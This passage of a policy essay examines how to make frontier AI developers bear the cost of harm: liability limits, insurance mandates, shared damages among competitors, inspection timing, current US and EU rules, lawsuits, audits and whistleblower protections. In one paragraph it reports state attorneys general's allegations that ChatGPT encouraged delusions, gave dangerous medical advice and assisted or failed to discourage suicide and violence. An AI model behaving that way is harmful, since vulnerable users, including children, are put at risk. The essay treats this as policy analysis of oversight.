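Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about 70 times the $228 billion. Anthropic's IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). If one of its AI systems caused $16 trillion in harm, Anthropic's owners would lose their entire stake and still bear only about 9% of the cost.

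Based on these figures, Anthropic seems far from judgment-proof for ordinary accidents, and its owners seem to have a great deal to lose from a bad one. The damage from a catastrophe, however, could exceed what the company can pay. It should treat a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster as a $2 billion expected cost, but if it can pay only $228 billion, its expected liability is $456 million. Damages for near misses could make up the difference if the chance of a successful near-miss lawsuit were at least 0.9%, since the award needed would then be no more than $228 billion, but nobody knows whether the chance is that high. A start-up that adapts somebody else's open-weight model may be unable to pay even for an ordinary accident.

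### Would insurers make AI safer?

Weil suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer would be allowed to deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors agreed to set aside enough money. This is also advance approval, given by an insurer instead of a government official.

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. Specialist policies exist, but the largest pay only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage, less than a sixth of the award in Weil's example.

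Insurers might not offer catastrophic cover even if AI developers could afford the premium. If a $100 billion loss had a 0.2% chance of happening each year, the expected cost would be $200 million a year, but the insurer would need access to the full $100 billion from the first day and would have to trust the 0.2% estimate. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). If no insurer would offer the cover, requiring it would effectively ban any company that could not set aside the money itself.

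Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer even if they offered cover. They base this on cyber insurance. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Insurers judged customers' security by questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set premiums mostly by revenue or industry, so customers that improved their security often paid no less. The lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes preferred not to record what had gone wrong, in case the victims sued.

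CSIS is more positive about the same history and argues that cyber insurers shaped companies' security while Congress was still debating it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, a standard precaution. The two accounts can both be right, because insurers can spread a precaution that everyone knows to be useful but are much less help when nobody knows which precautions work, as is still the case for the most serious AI risks.

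Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, proposes a narrower insurance requirement that would cover only catastrophes. A single specialized insurer, ideally owned by its customers, would serve a few major developers, and no developer could meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. The insurer might inspect developers closely because it would have few to study and a great deal to lose. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The scheme also needs to be backed by liability because, as Weil and Arnold (2025) argue, insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

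CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a public fund for losses too large for private insurers. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what nuclear power companies have to pay after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit. Weil objects that such a limit would remove the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. A limit may be acceptable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a very powerful AI system safe.

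### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman would require the other leading developers to pay any damages that the responsible company could not. Many American states similarly require insurers to jointly cover the claims of an insurer that fails. Victims would receive more money, and each developer would have a reason to watch its competitors, whose technology it understands better than most officials do.

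Suppose five developers each have $100 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $300 billion disaster. If each is liable only for its own disasters, its expected cost is $100 million a year, and the victims of a disaster are left with $200 billion in uncompensated losses. If the other four cover the shortfall equally, each developer also expects to pay $200 million a year for its competitors' disasters. Together, the five then bear the full expected harm of $1.5 billion a year.

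But a developer that eliminated its own risk would still save only $100 million, the same as before. The other $200 million depends on what its competitors do. Friedman would have safer companies pay a smaller share, but suggests measuring risk by factors such as computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. The proposal would therefore work mainly through pressure between competitors, who guard their secrets from one another. Friedman suggests they could agree on safety practices and outside audits, and would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

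Companies might also take more risks if others would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others pay only after the responsible company runs out of money. The arrangement could still fall short when victims needed it most, because a disaster that ruined one AI company could sharply reduce the value of the others.

### Judging the decision or the outcome

Governments can also penalize a developer for unsafe conduct before anyone gets hurt. To do so, they must decide what counts as unsafe and when to check for it. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) separates these two questions. A rule can apply before a company trains a model (such as a ban on using certain data), between training and deployment (such as a test the model must pass), or after deployment (such as a limit on how bad the results can be). In each case, the regulator can check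 compliance at that stage or later.

The stage between training and deployment is unusual because a bank can run a model on thousands of invented applicants before any real customer applies, whereas it cannot inspect all of a loan officer's future decisions.

In an example from a draft of the paper, a lender trains a model and then chooses a risky or a cautious lending policy. In a quarter of cases, the training data show that the economy will certainly be bad. In the rest, there is a two-thirds chance of a good one. The lender always earns more from the risky policy, but the regulator wants that policy only when the data look promising. The table shows average results in points, assuming inspecting the lender's decision costs the regulator 0.4 points.

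| Regulation | Lender's policy | Regulator's result | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty for any bad outcome | Always cautious | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before every deployment | Risky only when the data look good | 2.35 | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Risky only when the data look good | 2.65 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious, because even a sensible risk may end badly. Inspection avoids this because the regulator judges whether the decision was reasonable given what the lender knew. Inspection costs least when the regulator inspects only after a bad outcome, which happens a quarter of the time. Gillis and colleagues note that a lighter penalty for bad outcomes would also have produced the right choices here, but only because of the particular figures in this example.

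An AI rule might bar companies from releasing any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. An agency could enforce it by checking every model before release, or by inspecting a company's records after something went wrong. Inspecting records afterwards is cheaper, but it assumes that the penalty is large enough to deter the company and that society can tolerate the first bad outcome. Gillis and colleagues recommend checking before deployment when little punishment is possible afterwards, as with catastrophes.

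The model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) also supports combining the methods. Neither approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best result, but if testing is cheap, compulsory testing together with liability comes close, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm they do. In another version of the paper, they recommend that the regulator first decide whether an AI model can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on risk would not be ideal, partly because developers disagree about how large the risk is and the regulator cannot see what they really believe.

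### What current rules require

Current rules for developers of general-purpose models fall mostly between a licence and a lawsuit.

| Rule | Start | Before release | After release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks | Developers report serious incidents; the EU can order a model off the market | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
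| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety plan and a report on each new model | Developers report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety plan | Developers report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Developers give the government early access to some models | – | None (voluntary) |
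| White House accord | September 2026 | Companies set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | Auditors can continue their work | None (voluntary) |

None of these rules requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The AI Act does ban some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and Tran treats the Act as a leading example of the preventive approach.

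The executive order comes closest to advance review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies use secret tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. The agencies then ask the developer for up to 30 days' access before it shares the model with anyone else, including selected partners. Developers can decline to take part. The government also has stronger powers, and according to CSIS it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

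The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

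The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter, or $1 million about every eight minutes. If breaking a safety rule would bring a company $20 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. Under the AI Act, a fine of 3% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. If the chance of paying that fine were above 2%, its expected cost would exceed the $20 million gain.

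But an American company that breaks a safety law may lose much more than the fine. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat such a violation as strong evidence of negligence, which makes it easier for victims to win damages. In the EU, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but a revised directive on defective products now covers software and eases victims' burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have to apply it from 9 December 2026.

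### Suing over past harm and suing to prevent it

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

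The states are trying to impose a sanction on OpenAI. They can point to particular people and conversations, and a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what its product did. Voluntary commitments may gain some legal force in the same way, because a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one could face a claim that it misled the public.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). If they won, the court would impose an upfront restriction that no legislature had passed.

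The nonprofits have the harder case because they must persuade a judge to stop a lawful and very valuable activity over harm that has not happened. A mistaken order could also do far more harm than a mistaken award of damages. But nobody could sue for damages after the disaster that the nonprofits fear.

The companies' own warnings could count against them in both kinds of case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A company has to disclose such risks to investors, but having done so, it could hardly claim after an accident that nobody had foreseen them.

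### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

An agency needs to know what happens inside a company both to block a dangerous release and to punish one. If breaking a safety rule earns a developer $20 million and an outside agency has a 5% chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed $400 million to deter the developer. If audits, compulsory reports and employees' tips raise the chance to 40%, a fine of just over $50 million is enough. An agency that learned of the violation early enough could also stop the release.

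Incident reports are especially important for Weil's proposal, because nobody can win damages for a near miss that the company keeps secret. The reports would also supply some of the data that insurers lack. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore support California's decision to emphasize reporting in SB 53 after the governor vetoed an earlier bill that relied more on liability. CSIS recommends a national database modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems.

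Without such duties, the threat of a lawsuit can lead companies to provide less information. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer might avoid investigating its model's dangers because the results could later help victims prove negligence. Legislators can require the tests and records, or treat them as evidence that the company was careful. Reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations would help for the reasons Kaplow and Shavell give, as long as the companies did not expect much larger damages to follow.

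Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects certain employees who report that their company's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that it has broken the law. This protection should make detection more likely, because employees who saw a colleague lose a career for speaking up would probably keep quiet.

Auditors have to measure the right thing. Gillis and colleagues point out that a simplified description of a model may hide the choice on which the company and the public disagree. For example, an audit could confirm that a developer had a safety team without revealing whether managers had overruled the team to meet a launch date.

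The auditor's independence also matters. Under the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors, and an auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists sees a different weakness in the executive order, which has the director of the National Security Agency both set the secret standard and decide which models meet it. The federation recommends using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money and already have staff and facilities that can handle secret work.
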